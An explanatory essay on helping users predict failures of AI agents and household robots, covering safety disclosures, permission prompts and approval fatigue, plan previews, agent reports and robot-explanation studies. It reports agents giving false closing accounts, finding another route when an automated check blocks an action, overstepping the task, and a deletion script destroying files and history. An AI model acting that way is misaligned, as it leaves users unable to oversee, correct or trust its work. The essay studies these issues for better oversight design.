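The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says developers are withholding safety evidence. The Index supports a weaker claim, because it covers only what researchers could find in public. A company with an empty entry may have kept its test results private or never run the tests.

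Even a complete system card may not help users predict failures in an everyday task. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for false statements, resistance to misuse, and abilities relevant to cyberattacks and weapons, among other things. Those tests matter to society, but someone who wants a folder sorted learns little from most of them about whether the agent will misfile a contract.

Product pages are shorter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) ends with a warning that users should review high-stakes changes to "production infrastructure" themselves, even when the automated check is on. A programmer can act on that because a company's live database clearly counts, but a professor with a folder of lecture notes would probably conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them. The warning also doesn't identify which actions the check is likely to misjudge.

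Home robot owners can infer from 1X's offer of a remote expert only that the robot may fail at unfamiliar chores. Figure's success rates for separate chores are easier to use, since an owner who knows that the robot did worst at tidying toys can plan to check for toys it missed.

### A long list or a short warning

Few users would read a list of every kind of failure that developers know about. Bansal and colleagues point out that the document for GPT-4 ran to more than 60 pages, and they suggest lighter introductions for casual users. A shorter list would be easier to read, but users would still have to work out which failures could affect the task they are about to delegate.

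A warning tied to the task can do that. In the earlier example, 2% of test copies contained hidden links to live files. If agents clean up 10,000 such copies, a standing warning about links appears 10,000 times, though only about 200 copies contain them, and a user who ignores it is right 98% of the time. Software that checks for links and warns only when it finds them would show the warning about 200 times and could name the folders at risk.

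According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent uses the same chat interface to answer questions and to act on websites, so users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. A one-line warning before the first action could tell users that the agent is about to act on a website.

These warnings cover only the hazards that someone thought to check for, and users may assume they are safe when no warning appears. Warnings could also become so frequent that people stop reading them. The long list is therefore still worth publishing for the people who write the checks and for administrators who choose an agent for a whole company, even though it is too long to rely on users to read it.

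### Plans and progress displays

A plan preview can show how the agent has filled the gaps in an instruction. If the plan for "make my photos smaller" includes replacing the originals, the user can predict the loss and prevent it. Users seem to pay attention to plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users probably reject some plans only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. A plan also can't show faults in a script the agent hasn't written yet.

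Once an agent starts work, users depend on what it displays. In the Index, 10 of the 30 agents showed a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's reasoning. Six others showed only a summary of the reasoning. Five had a "watch mode" for supervising critical steps live.

These displays are most useful when the user can step in. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. But Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use gave users no easy way to intervene or redirect a task once it had started. Someone watching either agent might see a mistake coming and be unable to correct it, though they might still learn something for next time if they understood what they saw.

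### How permission prompts lose their value

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for routine commands, so the high rate isn't alarming in itself. To find out whether people notice the exceptions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

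Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone who could lose a database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The automated check may also do worse on commands that are harder to judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated systems missed some actions the user hadn't authorised when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

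The fall from 17% to 5% changes what a prompt is worth. On average, a prompt saves more than it costs only if

$$d\,c\,L > t$$

where $d$ is the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the chance that the user catches a dangerous one, $L$ the time a dangerous command would cost the user, and $t$ the time it takes to answer a prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that each takes five seconds. When users catch 17%, prompts are worthwhile if a dangerous command would cost more than about 8 hours of work. When they catch 5%, it has to cost about 28 hours.

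Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. It is partly rational, because after 50 harmless prompts, a user who expects the next one to be harmless will nearly always be right. But knowing that dangerous commands are rare doesn't help the user recognise one.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts the agent. Any system that learns what to allow from a user's past decisions could treat approvals given out of tiredness as preferences.

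Many users choose to see fewer permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of command-line users have written standing rules that allow certain commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Even a narrow rule may not suit a situation that arises weeks later.

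*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage to files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among those 80, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the consequences clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

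Prompts could show effects instead of commands. Before the September deletion, a useful prompt would have been "Delete 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the test copy". A user could refuse that without knowing what a junction is. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Both ideas require software to work out the effects beforehand, which is difficult when a script selects what to delete as it runs.

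Some products show the exact changes to a file before the agent makes them. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts still show a raw command on one line, and some show only "Allow this action?"

Another approach is to ask less often. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. If all the dangerous commands were among the remaining 16%, each prompt would be about six times as likely to involve one. In the example above, the loss that justifies a prompt would fall from about 8 hours to a little over one. But the sandbox needs the right boundaries, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents go beyond the task while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use.

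Anthropic's automated check removes most approval prompts. Among Claude Code sessions that the company's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the check may well prevent harm. It does little to help users predict failures, however, because when it blocks an action, Claude usually finds another route by itself, so the user may never learn what the agent was about to do.

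### The agent's report and other evidence

An agent's closing message may be the only account of the work that its user reads, and Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit that such accounts are sometimes false. Other software can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | Choices the user didn't know about, if the agent mentions them | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
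| A list of changed files | Files the agent skipped or shouldn't have touched | Whether the new contents are right |
| A log of commands | The command that caused the damage | What a script did, if the log shows only its name |
| A replay of the screen | Which buttons the agent clicked and what it typed | Changes that never appeared on the screen |

If an agent claims to have updated 15 files and the list shows 14, the user knows something is wrong without reading any of the files. Software could make that comparison and report only the mismatch, which would take seconds to read. The list has to be stored where the agent can't alter it, since the September script destroyed the project's version history along with the files.

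Comparing the two accounts also helps with later tasks. After a few months, a user might know that an agent's messages are accurate about what it changed but often omit what it skipped. They could then check for skipped files and spend less time checking the reported changes. Someone who reads only the messages can't learn this, however many tasks they delegate. Some users may be unable to compare the accounts. Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether many of the business agents let customers monitor individual runs.

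### Robots that explain their mistakes

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, asked 162 people online to judge stories about a household robot that couldn't do what its owner wanted. In one story, the owner asks it to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the house has told it to keep off the counter, so it puts them on the table. Each participant read one of six stories in four versions, and the researchers sorted their written answers.

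| What the robot did | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing and gave no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Found a workaround and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Found a workaround and gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Found a workaround and gave reasons for the conflict and the workaround | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were also higher with a workaround, and higher still with the more detailed explanations. The robot found a workaround in each of the last three versions, so the rise from 47.5% to 76.5% seems to come from better explanations making people more accepting of what the robot had done.

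There is less evidence that explanations helped people predict what the robot would do next. In 24% of the answers about the two fuller explanations, people wrote that the details helped them understand the robot's abilities and how to adapt future requests. The researchers didn't test whether these people were right. One participant concluded that saying "kitchen" would be enough next time, because the robot seemed "capable of knowing what is best to do".

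That conclusion could turn out badly in another of the six stories, where the owner asks the robot to walk the dogs. The robot physically can't, so it opens the back door and lets them out. Here, 65% considered the workaround inappropriate, mostly because the dogs could escape and the house was open. An owner who had come to trust the robot's judgement with groceries would hardly have expected it to do this.

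In a second study, 24 people met a physical robot and discussed workarounds that created risks to safety or privacy, or extra work for the user. Seven of the eight people in the safety group considered the danger severe, and five of the eight wanted the robot to stop rather than improvise when safety was at stake, even if it could explain itself well afterwards.

*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether prior expectations change the effect of an explanation. Its two robots were Furhat, a stationary head with an expressive projected face, and Pepper, a wheeled humanoid whose face doesn't move. In a first study with 200 valid responses, a short video of the robot working well or badly in a restaurant changed how people rated its abilities.

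The main study had 415 valid responses. People watched one of the restaurant videos and then saw the same robot make three mistakes in a museum. For half of the participants, the robot apologised after each mistake and gave a one-sentence reason. Explanations improved impressions of Furhat, especially among people with low expectations, but made little difference for Pepper. Yadollahi and colleagues suggest that a robot's body and style of interaction may matter. The two robots also made partly different mistakes, and only Pepper dropped something, so the study can't isolate the effect of the face.

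The robot Pepper said it dropped the object because the object was too heavy. If that were true, an owner could use it to predict which objects Pepper would drop next. But the robots' mistakes were staged and their explanations scripted. Furhat's ratings still rose, so a higher rating doesn't show that people understood why the robot failed.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) also suggests that trust and understanding do not always change together. In the experiment, 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or not closing its gripper. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw one of each. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure.

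Seeing the same failure repeatedly, instead of three different ones, made no significant difference to trust. After the second failure, people who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent than those who saw the same one, but this difference disappeared by the third.

The robot's response to a failure had a clearer effect on trust. The robot ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the error and corrected it where possible. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged the failure in either way than when it ignored it. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague and precise acknowledgements, even though the precise one came with a repair. But only the precise one, "I didn't fully close my gripper", gives a person something to watch for.

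Two older studies measured more than trust. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), participants saw simulated robot failures and had to identify each cause and suggest a fix, first without explanations and then in twelve more cases. According to Yadollahi and colleagues, explanations that included the context and the robot's earlier actions were the most useful to non-experts. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) set out to measure how well people resolved a robot's failures and how satisfied they were.

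Diagnosis is closer to prediction than trust in a robot is, but it starts from a failure that has already happened. The puzzle experiment could also have tested prediction by asking each person, before the sixth puzzle, what would go wrong next and at which piece. The researchers could then have compared the answers of people who had heard "I didn't fully close my gripper" with the answers of people who had heard only that something might have gone wrong.
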